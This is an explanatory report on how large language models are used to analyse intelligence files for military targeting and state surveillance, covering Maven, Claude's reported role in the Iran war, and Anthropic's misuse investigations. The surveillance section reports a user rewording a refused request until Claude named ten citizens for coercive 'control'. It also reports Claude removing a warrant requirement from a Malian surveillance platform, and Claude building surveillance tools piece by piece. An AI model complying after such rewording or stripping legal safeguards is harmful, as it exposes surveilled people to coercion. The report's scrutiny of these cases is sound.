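# Using large language models to analyse intelligence files for target selection: what is plausible and what is overstated

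## Intelligence files, target selection and language models

Target selection, or targeting, is the process by which an armed force decides which people, places and equipment to attack, in what order and with what. Much of this work is reading intelligence files, which are any stored records that an agency holds about people or places, such as an intercepted call, an interrogation report, a captured personnel form or a database entry for a building. In what armed forces call target development, analysts use these files to try to establish who or what a possible target is, why it matters and whether the law permits an attack. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text well, and armed forces and security services now use them on this material. The practice involves several programs and many people, which go wrong in different ways, but in public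 debate people tend to treat "the AI" as a single program that takes in everything an agency knows and produces a list of people to kill.

### What the files contain

Agencies rarely publish their files, but one large collection from inside an armed group has come out. In early 2016 a man who described himself as a disillusioned former Islamic State fighter gave NBC News about 11,000 of the group's documents, mostly intake forms for new recruits. NBC passed them to the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. Dodwell, Milton and Rassler (2016) describe how they sorted the documents in *The Caliphate's Global Workforce*. About 6,700 were duplicates. Most were exact copies, but in many cases two forms covered the same man and each held a detail the other lacked. Recruits filled in the forms in different ways and spelled names inconsistently. Some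 gave their real names and others a kunya, an honorific such as "father of Omar" that many fighters use. The researchers also had to convert everything from Arabic script into English. They were left with 4,188 incoming recruits, plus several hundred names from other kinds of document.

Dodwell and colleagues could match about 98 percent of the documents to records that the US Department of Defense already held. That is good evidence that the papers were real, though recruits may still have lied on them. The researchers couldn't tell whether they had the whole set or the output of one regional office. The collection listed only 36 recruits from Iraq and 126 from Syria, the two countries where the group was strongest, and they thought it highly unlikely that these were all the locals who had joined. Anyone who treated the files as representative of the whole organisation would have concluded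 that almost all its members were foreigners.

This was a favourable case, because the files were one organisation's own paperwork on a more or less standard form. Intercepts and interrogation reports reach the analyst at second or third hand, so many services grade both the source and the information. The source gets a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the information gets a number from 1 (completely credible) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean unknown, so software that treats the grades as a scale would wrongly rank an F below an E. Analysts are supposed to assign the letter and number independently, but they tend to pair good letters with good numbers, and most reports reportedly end up as B2. The grades therefore separate strong reports from weak ones less well than the scheme suggests.

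Records also go out of date. During the 2026 war on Iran, an American missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry found that the building had belonged to the military base next door until a fence went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps the database, apparently missed the change and left in place an entry that had been correct when it was written.

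### From the commander's request to the strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American manual on targeting, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) set out almost the same cycle of six phases, some of which can run at the same time. The cycle starts when a commander states what the operation should achieve, which kinds of target take priority and who may approve targets.

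Intelligence staff then build up a database of candidates, starting with the adversary as a system and working down to single entities. For an insurgency, the American manual suggests looking at the core leadership, the military and political arms, the financial network and popular support. Each candidate gets an electronic folder, which analysts add to as they learn more. American doctrine defines a target as something that performs a function for the adversary, so a folder on a person has to show what that person does, not just who they know. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that "the target's real importance lies in its relationship to other targets", which explains much of the interest in mapping organisations.

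Staff keep a separate no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other places that the law or the force's own rules protect. Errors in the underlying records carry over to the list, so a school that the database still shows as part of a barracks will be missing from it.

A candidate becomes a target when a board validates it. In NATO the commander of the operation chairs this board or delegates the chair, and operations, intelligence and legal staff support it. They check the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement, and NATO also requires a check on the accuracy and credibility of the sources. American doctrine adds an optional step, vetting, in which intelligence agencies examine whether the target is what the folder describes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve vetting for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or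 dual use, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. If software multiplies the candidates while the agencies stay the same size, the agencies can vet a smaller share of them. Another Pentagon manual warns in bold type that carelessness at this stage can have "negative strategic repercussions", as Aftergood reported in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (2016).

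Next, specialists called weaponeers match each target to the available weapons, and trained staff estimate the likely harm to nearby civilians. American doctrine forbids commanders to decide on these estimates alone. In some accounts, a lawyer reviews the target after the weaponeer. NATO wants legal advisers involved from the beginning, but the commander remains responsible. The commander then approves a ranked list of targets, and planners assign units to carry out the strikes. The units must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Finally, staff assess the damage and the effect of the strike, and may recommend another. NATO's version of this phase includes tracking civilian casualties. The results feed into the next round of targeting, so an error in a target folder can persist after the strike it caused.

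The standard timetable for American air operations runs 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the missions, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Developing and nominating targets takes 24 of those hours, and choosing weapons and aircraft takes 30, with some overlap. Much of the file work on planned targets is done before this period begins, because regional commands maintain target databases in advance. Unexpected targets go through a faster procedure, usually within the current day, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know less about them before the attack.

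### What a language model does with documents

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Further training makes the continuations useful, so that a question leads to an answer and a long report followed by the word "summarise" leads to a summary.

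The main uses of language models with intelligence files are search, summary, translation, question answering and extraction. Extraction means turning prose into database entries. In an invented example, an interrogation report records a prisoner saying that Abu Omar paid the rent on a house where Khalid slept. Extraction should yield two entries, one linking Abu Omar to the house by a payment and one linking Khalid to the house by his stay. A person can easily do this for one report, but a model is attractive because it can do it for a hundred thousand, in several languages.

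Few tests on military text have been published, and they are already old. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, had Microsoft's Copilot summarise a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report. It summarised them well and kept the essential points when they asked for other lengths and formats. But when they repeated a conversation about possible uses on another day, they got a different list. Copilot then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, and current models are far better, so the test is a poor guide to present quality. The variation is more likely to persist, because it can arise whenever a program draws the next token at random from the model's probabilities.

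A language model is not trained on an agency's secret files unless the agency adds them to the training data. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software splits the files into passages and indexes them, often by turning each passage into a list of numbers that places it near others of similar meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds the closest passages and adds them to the model's input along with the question. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) proposes this arrangement for classified networks with no outside connection. The model finds and explains passages from technical manuals that can run to hundreds of pages, while the analyst traces each conclusion to its source and makes the decision.

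Retrieval makes invention less likely but doesn't prevent it, because the model still writes its answer by predicting plausible text. In the fictional example, it might report that Abu Omar finances Khalid's cell. The prisoner mentioned neither financing nor a cell, but in the model's training text, men who pay for such houses are often financiers. The search may also return passages about two different men called Abu Omar, and the answer may merge them. If an analyst asks who commands the cell and no file names a commander, the model should answer that the files don't show this, but it may instead name the man the passages mention most. Researchers call such fluent but unsupported statements hallucinations. References to the source passages help only if somebody reads those passages, because the model can cite a real passage that doesn't support its conclusion. Omissions are harder to spot,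 because the answer looks just as complete when the search misses a report that spells Khalid's name differently.

### Image recognition and scoring

Two other kinds of software often appear in the same news stories. One is image recognition, which marks objects such as trucks or people in pictures or video. It was used in war years before chatbots were. The Pentagon's Project Maven trained such programs on drone footage and had them in use in Iraq and Syria by December 2017. According to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat has said that they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. The software had detected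 the vehicle but had not established who was inside it.

A scoring system turns facts about a person into a number that represents how likely that person is to belong to a group. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer by campaigners against civilian harm, illustrates this with a fictional attack. The army scores residents from 1 to 10 based on their call records, social media contacts and sightings on street cameras, and classes anyone who scores seven or above as an enemy fighter. Airwars says systems of this type rely on decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests that a program has learned from example cases. A chatbot will also produce a number if asked to rate a person from 1 to 10, but it does so by predicting text, and nobody can know what a seven means unless someone has checked such ratings against known cases.

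In practice, one program's output often becomes another's input. In the Airwars story, an automatic translation of a text message contains the words "launching soon", which triggers an emergency procedure that gives an analyst three minutes to review a man's score. A language model can therefore contribute to a wrong score without calculating it. Decision-support systems, which gather, sort or rank information for the person who decides, show the outputs of many such programs on one screen. The best known is the American military's Maven Smart System. When a strike goes wrong, blaming "the AI" doesn't identify which program was at fault, if any was.

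### Networks, and four different claims

Analysts who want to understand an organisation often draw it as a network, with points for people and lines for ties, which are recorded links such as calls, meetings or payments. In the invented report, Abu Omar and Khalid both have a link to the house, and the analyst has to decide whether that counts as a tie between them. The 4,188 recruits in the Islamic State files form nearly 8.8 million possible pairs, and for almost any pair the lack of a recorded tie may mean that the two never met or only that nobody recorded their contact. In their doctrine, NATO makes human network analysis a basis of target development, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff use social network analysis against what they call threat networks.

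News reports tend to condense all of this. Defense One quotes the Washington Post as reporting that AI tools were helping to "gather intelligence, pick targets, plan bombing missions and assess battle damage" in Iran. There are at least four separate claims about using language models on intelligence files, and evidence for one often does not support the next.

The most modest claim is that the model reads files faster than people do. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, has said that AI tools can reduce work that takes hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco open their study with this remark. Cooper was talking about AI tools in general and only about time, so his remark doesn't show how much of the gain comes from language models or how many errors come with it.

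A larger claim is that the model reconstructs the organisation, showing an agency who belongs to it and who answers to whom. Speed is irrelevant to this claim. Even a program that read all 11,000 Islamic State documents without a mistake would have found only 162 Iraqis and Syrians. Testing the claim requires an organisation whose real structure is known from another source.

Even if the map is right, the model may not identify who matters, because a person's position in a network is only evidence of importance. A driver may be in touch with everyone, while a leader who avoids telephones hardly appears. "Matters" can also mean formal rank, influence over others or the damage that losing the person would do, and American doctrine focuses mostly on the damage.

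The claim that causes the most alarm is that the model picks whom to attack. Taken literally, it means that software does the work of the validation board, the lawyer and the commander, but Cooper insists that humans will always make the final decision. That assurance does not address the weaker claim that the model determines which names reach the board. If a program has ranked several thousand people and the staff have time to review only fifty, the ranking has already excluded nearly everyone and put those fifty forward as suspects.

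## What governments are known to have done

Governments keep most of this work secret, so the public record mixes evidence of very different quality. Officials have made some claims under their own names. Journalists have attributed others to unnamed sources, who may well know what happened but whom nobody else can question. The rest is inference from contracts, product demonstrations or the traces that users leave on a company's servers. A single news story often combines all three. For example, an official confirms that a program was in use, an unnamed source describes what it did, and the headline writer infers that a language model picked the targets.

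### Maven Smart System

The best-documented case is the American military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington. It draws on unpublished Palantir documents, interviews with people in the industry and *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. According to Manson, the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, took in 179 data sources in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. The system can combine drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Before it existed, analysts moved between systems that couldn't exchange data, and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was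 Project Maven's first director, has said analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

In September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that the Maven Smart System had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

The usual evidence that Maven saves staff comes from exercises that the army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff, a comparison that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also cite. But Claude was added to Maven only at the end of 2024, so nearly all of that saving must have come from other software. The evidence for language models is much weaker. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence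 Agency, which analyses satellite images, told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats both numbers without explaining how they were measured.

The Palantir documents describe several tools that use a language model. Maven Threads analyses documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's information and software, and Maven Logic lets non-programmers build functions that call a language model. Another feature helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the geospatial agency until 2025, told Manson that language models also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns over time in thousands of image detections.

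Threads comes closest to reading intelligence files. None of these descriptions mentions working out who belongs to an organisation or who leads it, though an analyst could use a general document tool for that. There is good evidence that the military has such tools, since it comes from the manufacturer and a named former official. How often analysts use them on files about people is unknown.

In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that Anthropic's model, Claude, would be available on classified networks through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects Maven to language models. Anthropic was the first of the leading AI developers to work on those networks. Maven's language features ran on Claude until the Pentagon began to replace the model in 2026.

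### Venezuela and the war on Iran

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, in January 2026 (Business Standard gives the correct month; CSIS incorrectly gives February). Press reports summarised by Defense One indicated that Pentagon leaders had used Anthropic's tools, including Claude, to plan the mission. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), officials cited Claude's use in the capture as one cause of their dispute with the company. Claude's use is therefore fairly well established, but none of these accounts explains what it did. CSIS says only that it ran through an unspecified Palantir system. Nobody needed software to establish who Maduro was or why he mattered, so the raid doesn't show whether a model can identify the important people in an organisation.

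The war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, has produced much more evidence. American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and over 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said publicly that Maven helped them do this. The total is not a count of people whom software found in intelligence files, though both critics and admirers quote it as a measure of what AI can do. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives part of the White House's breakdown, which includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in the industrial base. Analysts can find targets such as radars and factories in satellite images, without using files on individuals.

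Officials have confirmed only in passing that Claude was involved. On 17 March Stanley said that it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other companies' models months earlier, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Neither man described what Claude had been doing. In a video briefing on 11 March, Admiral Cooper said that "a variety of advanced AI tools" sift data, but he did not name any of them.

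For the details, the public has had to rely on people who won't give their names. Three of them told the Washington Post that Maven was helping to find and prioritise targets in Iran and that Claude was embedded in it. Two said that most parts of the military now used the combination daily. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprints part of that report. Two of the Post's sources also said that during the planning "Maven, powered by Claude" had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance, in a passage that the blogger Reece (2026) quotes. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command had used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles, according to Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

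Later accounts were more definite but added no evidence. The Decoder, relying on the Post and the Guardian, described the war as the first in which the American military used generative AI at scale to select targets. Klare writes that commanders can ask the combined system for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior enemy commanders, ranked by strategic importance. If so, the system would be ranking people as well as equipment. Klare gives no source for this description, so it is weaker evidence than the Post's report.

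### Did Claude rank the targets?

Defense One, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, gives a much more modest account, in which Claude helps coordinate Maven's other modules and makes them simpler for the operator to use, but does not itself recommend targets. Defense One adds that Maven was already combining data and assessing bomb damage before language models existed, so Claude looks like an optional extra.

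That is a good argument that Maven could work without Claude, but it doesn't show what Claude did in Maven. The Jerusalem Post cites a Reuters report that Maven uses many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's technology. This suggests that Claude was more deeply embedded in Maven than a chat window would be, although a workflow could do anything from tidying up a summary to drawing up a list of targets.

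The two accounts may also describe the same events. The Post's sources attributed the suggestions to Maven and Claude together. If an officer typed a request for the most important air defence sites in one province, for example, Claude could turn it into a database search, another module could return the sites in a priority order that staff had set months before, and Claude could write up the result. The officer could then honestly say that Maven, powered by Claude, had suggested and prioritised targets, even though Joshi could also honestly say that Claude had recommended nothing.

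Claude may instead have read the target folders and ranked the targets itself. The ranking would then be text prediction, and a differently worded request might produce a different one. An auditor can trace a bad database ranking to the entry that caused it, but would find it much harder to trace the cause of a bad ranking composed by a model. The published accounts of the Iran war don't show which of these happened.

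An American defence official has said that models of this kind might rank lists of targets. The statement does not show that this happened in Iran, but it makes it harder to argue that the Pentagon would only ever let a language model pass messages between other programs.

The word "recommend" causes some of the confusion. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a target, and Maven then compares the distance, fuel and time to strike for the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it. Someone who says that Maven recommends strikes may mean only that it helps the user choose a weapon.

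Maven's role in the bombing and the use of Anthropic's products in the same operations are both officially confirmed. Unnamed sources say that the combined system suggested and ranked hundreds of targets. They may well be right, but the claim that Claude itself did the ranking is an inference.

What is known about Claude also describes an earlier version of the Pentagon's system. After a dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the department moved to other suppliers. By October 2026 it had stopped using the company's tools, according to a BBC report published in Spanish by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, faster than both. Michael was a party to the dispute,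 and his comments were about preference and speed, not how often the models are wrong.

Not all American officials have the best tools. One told Vincent anonymously that they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer as in four hours on government systems. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, and complained of being unable to build agents there (programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps). However, the platform's own task force had been training sailors to build agents in July. For classified work, Harper reports Mazol as saying that the department can't use commercial data centres to train a model on secret data, and that secure computing power is scarce and expensive.

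### Israel

Israel's military has gone further and trained a language model on intercepted communications. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had used large numbers of Palestinians' phone calls and text messages to teach a model spoken Arabic. The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about people under surveillance. A former intelligence technologist had spoken about the project at a public conference in Tel Aviv in 2024, and three former officials confirmed it to the reporters anonymously. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters couldn't establish whether the army had begun to use it. It is a different kind of program from Lavender, the scoring system that +972 Magazine had described a year earlier.

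Training on intercepts helps a model understand spoken Arabic in a way that retrieval alone does not. Most written Arabic is in the standard language, while people on the telephone speak dialect, with slang and half-finished sentences, and a model trained on little of this will misread it. But the model learns statistical patterns from the calls and doesn't keep a dependable record of each one with its date and speakers. If an analyst asks what a particular man said last week, the software still has to search the intercepts. The reports are therefore good evidence that Unit 8200 wanted a model that understood Palestinian speech, but much weaker evidence that it could answer questions about individuals correctly.

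The main source on AI's role in the June 2025 strikes on Iran, which killed senior generals and nuclear scientists, is an Israeli intelligence officer who helped choose the targets and spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The officer said that AI had helped staff sift large amounts of data quickly, in an effort that began the previous October. The officer's own task was to compile a list of Iranian generals, including where they worked and how they spent their free time.

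This sounds like target development from files, but the officer did not say what kind of AI it was. It could have been a language model, an older search program or a mixture. A regular army reveals a good deal about its hierarchy through appointments, uniforms and official photographs, so much of the work on the generals was probably finding out where known people would be, which is a different problem from identifying the leaders of a clandestine group.

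### Chinese and Iranian military work

The public evidence on China's armed forces concerns research more than operations. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Sciences, the army's main research institute, had adapted a version of Meta's Llama for military use. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning Meta publishes its parameters and anyone can run it without the company's supervision. The researchers intended their version, ChatBIT, to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions relevant to operational decisions. Their paper is evidence that they built the model, but not that any unit adopted it.

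Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more recent case, involving a user in China whom the company links, from account data and the content of the work, to research institutions that include the same academy. The user had Anthropic's model Claude write roughly 16 software modules for electronic warfare and for suppressing air defences, and took them through 12 versions. The software estimated what an opponent's radars could detect, ranked radars, missile sites, command posts and communications nodes by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming aircraft to them over several days. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, air bases and Patriot missile batteries.

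The software ranks targets, but Claude's documented role was to help build it. Once written, the ranking formula produces the same ranking from the same data whether or not a language model is present. The user had also connected the software to another model on an internal network, but Anthropic does not describe what that model did. Anthropic presents the user as a researcher and gives no evidence that Chinese forces have used the software. The targets were military equipment and installations, whose function is usually much easier to establish than a person's.

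Two cases linked to Iran more closely resemble work on intelligence files. Anthropic found that a user with links to Iran had Claude compile what the company calls targeting handbooks on American naval forces in the region, using only public material. The handbooks included a roster of American personnel and research on weaknesses in ships' systems. Another user with Iranian links built an automated profiling tool and ran it on hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. That user already had a list of names, so Claude was adding to files on people somebody else had chosen. Anthropic does not report that either user's work led to an attack.

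### Surveillance and internal security

The most detailed evidence concerns police and intelligence services that watch civilians, and it comes from the same investigation. Between January and July 2026, Anthropic shut down accounts that state agencies, their contractors and surveillance companies had used. It could see what the users asked for and what Claude produced, which is better evidence of a model's role than anything public about Maven. It had to infer who the users were, and it has low confidence in some of its conclusions. It rarely found out what happened to the people in the files. Anthropic selected its most notable cases and can see only how people use its own models, so we can't tell from Anthropic's report how common such use is.

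The Chinese users often wanted help with office work. One operation compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and people connected with Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. Its fixed template had headings for each person's activities relating to China, scandals and weak points that officials might exploit. According to Anthropic, a unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to one office producing thousands of investigations a month. This supports the claim that models save labour, but the company did not assess whether the dossiers were accurate.

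Another operation targeted Uyghurs in Syria, including armed units that had recently joined the new Syrian army. The person running it knew no Arabic and used Claude to analyse messages that other software had copied from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude worked out which names, numbers and accounts across platforms belonged to the same person, a task known as entity resolution. It also mapped networks and profiled people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment. The user then tried to recruit informants, with Claude translating their replies as they came in.

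In this case, a model linked people using raw messages, probably for an intelligence service, although Anthropic has only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. This does not show that Claude linked them correctly. A recruiter who contacts the wrong person can discover the mistake from the reply, with little harm to anyone else, but a mistake discovered after an air strike is too late to correct.

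In one case, Claude helped choose which people the state should act against. A user in China asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent, and Claude refused. The user then made a different request, and Claude produced guidance naming ten private citizens for what the security services call "control". The measures included intercepting people on their way to file a petition, coercive questioning, and close monitoring of their movements and messages.

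Anthropic identifies the user as a police academy student with links to an account that it believes belonged to a city's cyber police. News coverage made the case sound more official than this evidence allows. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* reports that the Chinese government used Claude to pick possible targets. Anthropic does not report that the police took any action against the ten people. Still, after one refusal, the user got a list of named people with a coercive measure for each.

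The Iranian case involved network analysis on a larger scale. Anthropic banned 16 accounts that it attributes, with high confidence, to two units working for Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse the social network in 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. Both units supplied information to a central case-management system called Arman. Each person's file in Arman holds their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab marked "action".

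Narrowing 155,216 tweets to 39 accounts was a real selection, and it determined whom the unit would watch. But tweets show who is prominent on Twitter, not necessarily who runs the opposition. Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it helped with much of the surveillance software, which can look like ordinary programming when a user asks for one piece at a time.

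Private companies sell this kind of analysis too. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it connects to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The user gave Claude social media posts by people in Iran and the Gulf in batches of about 25, and asked it to estimate each person's location, demographic group and political leaning and to rate its confidence. Anthropic doesn't mention any test of those ratings against people whose views were already known. It caught the project at the pilot stage, when profiling had already begun, and found no evidence that anyone had taken the later steps against real targets. Those steps, which journalists described in 2023 after obtaining an S2T brochure, include infiltrating private chat groups and breaking into people's devices.

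A single consultant, probably based in Bamako, the capital of Mali, used Claude to write most of a surveillance platform for the country's state intelligence service. The platform, called Lakana 360, runs on other models. It covers all three of Mali's mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, tries to infer secret meetings, and has a language model write a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the requirement for a warrant from the part that produces the dossiers.

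The dossiers came from models on the service's own computers, so banning the consultant's account ended the engineering help but left the platform running. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that other users had also switched to open-source models when the company's safeguards or bans blocked them. Klein thinks AI has so far made state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Anthropic could describe how the platform in Mali was built because the consultant had used Claude to build it, but it cannot see the dossiers that officers now request.

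## Three views of what the models add

People who follow this work closely disagree about how much language models matter to it. Some think the models transform targeting. Sceptics think they are a convenient interface to older software that does the main analysis. Critics fear the speed and volume of the output, however accurate it is. Nearly all of these people are selling a product, defending a programme or promoting a cause.

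### Short of time, not of data

The case that the models will transform analysis starts from a backlog. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock, and nobody ever watched the footage. Drew Cukor estimated that analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data. If he is right, an armed force already holds the answers to many of its questions, and collecting more would only add to the backlog. By his estimate, the same staff could do at most about 33 times as much analysis, even if gathering took no time.

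Admiral Cooper sees the time saved as an advantage over the enemy. He said in his March briefing that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. For example, a missile launcher that moves every few hours is a useful target only if staff can find it and get approval to strike it before it leaves.

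Cameron Stanley attributes much of the gain to having everything in one place. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and now they use one system to go from identifying a target to acting on it. Stanley also argues that the technology can save lives. He told a conference in May that people and machines both make mistakes, but that a team in which each checks the other should make fewer, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026).

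Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) summarises an interview in which Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, called the war on Iran the first large combat operation that AI really drove. He said the public thinks targeting means shooting, when it is "a very bureaucratic, large-scale doctrinal process". This is probably the best argument for language models in particular, because much of the process consists of folders, requests, legal reviews and approvals, and these models are good with text. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can search vast libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action.

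These supporters don't say that the software chooses whom to attack. Central Command's spokesperson told the journalist Katrina Manson that AI tools generate "points of interest". In a radio interview that UPR (2026) carried, Manson said this is military language for everything before a decision to target. The tools help supply a location, an elevation and a description. But a point of interest can be almost the same thing as a target. Early in the war in Ukraine, American staff passed "points of information" to the Ukrainians, a term that stopped just short of the legal definition of a target. Manson said in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026) that the Ukrainians sometimes responded within seconds of the American discovery.

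All these supporters have a stake in the system's success. Cooper commanded the campaign he was praising. In March the Pentagon ordered oversight of Maven to move to Stanley's office, and its 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. Cukor founded Project Maven and now works for the financial company TWG Global (Compass Points, *Maven*, 2026). The supporters also know the system far better than most of their critics do, and Cukor, at least, doesn't think the matter is settled. After the strike on the school in Minab, he predicted a review of where the human belongs in the process (Albergotti, *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*, 2026).

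### What the productivity figures measure

The most quoted evidence for this view is that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000. The comparison comes from Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors developed Maven. Palantir executives repeated it to investors later that year, according to The Stack's *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000*.

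Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. They deliberately left out details of a system in military use, so the study establishes that the small cell matched the "performance" of the large one, but not whether "performance" means targets per day, minutes per target or the share of targets that were correct. The large cell had worked in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and satellites, networks and ordinary office software improved in the twenty years between the two cells. The exercises ended with live rounds fired at practice targets, which is a poor test of whether anyone can establish from files that a man belongs to an armed group.

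The software in the study gave soldiers access to satellite data, highlighted objects in images and passed requests along the chain of command. Claude was not yet part of Maven, so the comparison can't measure what Claude or its successors added, but it is decent evidence that a well-designed system can replace a great deal of manual work. Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 shared these equally, each member would have 72 seconds per decision.

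The only headline figure about language models is a fivefold gain in targeting speed, which CSIS repeats from an unnamed official. The official may have meant that each target takes a fifth of the time, or that a shift produces five times as many targets.

The fivefold figure is unlikely to describe the whole process for planned targets. In the standard 72-hour American air cycle, developing and nominating targets takes 24 hours. Even if a model cut that to zero, the cycle would still take at least 48 hours, making it at best 1.5 times as fast. To make the whole cycle five times as fast, models would have to speed up work that takes at least 80 percent of the time. The figure is more plausible for a single stage, or for an urgent target that staff find and strike on the same day. If it multiplies the tenfold gain from image recognition, targeting is now 50 times as fast as before, but nobody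 has published a test of that.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, which CSIS also describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. But the number of targets struck depends on how many aircraft and missiles were in the region and how many target folders were ready beforehand, as well as on software.

The best public evidence that staff used language models in the war is the volume of text the models processed. Maven's users went through about 20 billion tokens on one day, and peak daily use rose to about 45 times its previous level. Breaking Defense notes that a heavy civilian user might use a quarter of a million tokens a day, so this was equivalent to 80,000 such users. Demand on that scale is hard to explain if the tools were useless. However, a program that rereads a long report ten times can use ten times the tokens without extracting any new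 information, and the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran of what this use had produced. In *Palantir defends its role in the kill chain*, the German technology site heise found no independently verifiable evidence for the success figures that speakers presented at Palantir's conference in March.

### An interface to older systems

Sceptics reply that most of the achievement comes from software that existed before the chatbots. Defense One called Claude an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other modules. Manson gives the models more credit, but she too told Bateman that they only speed up the steps that lead to a decision and don't find the targets through image recognition. *Kill Chain*, on the blog artificialbureaucracy, complains that by the time of the Iran war Maven had "sunk into the plumbing" while everyone argued about Claude.

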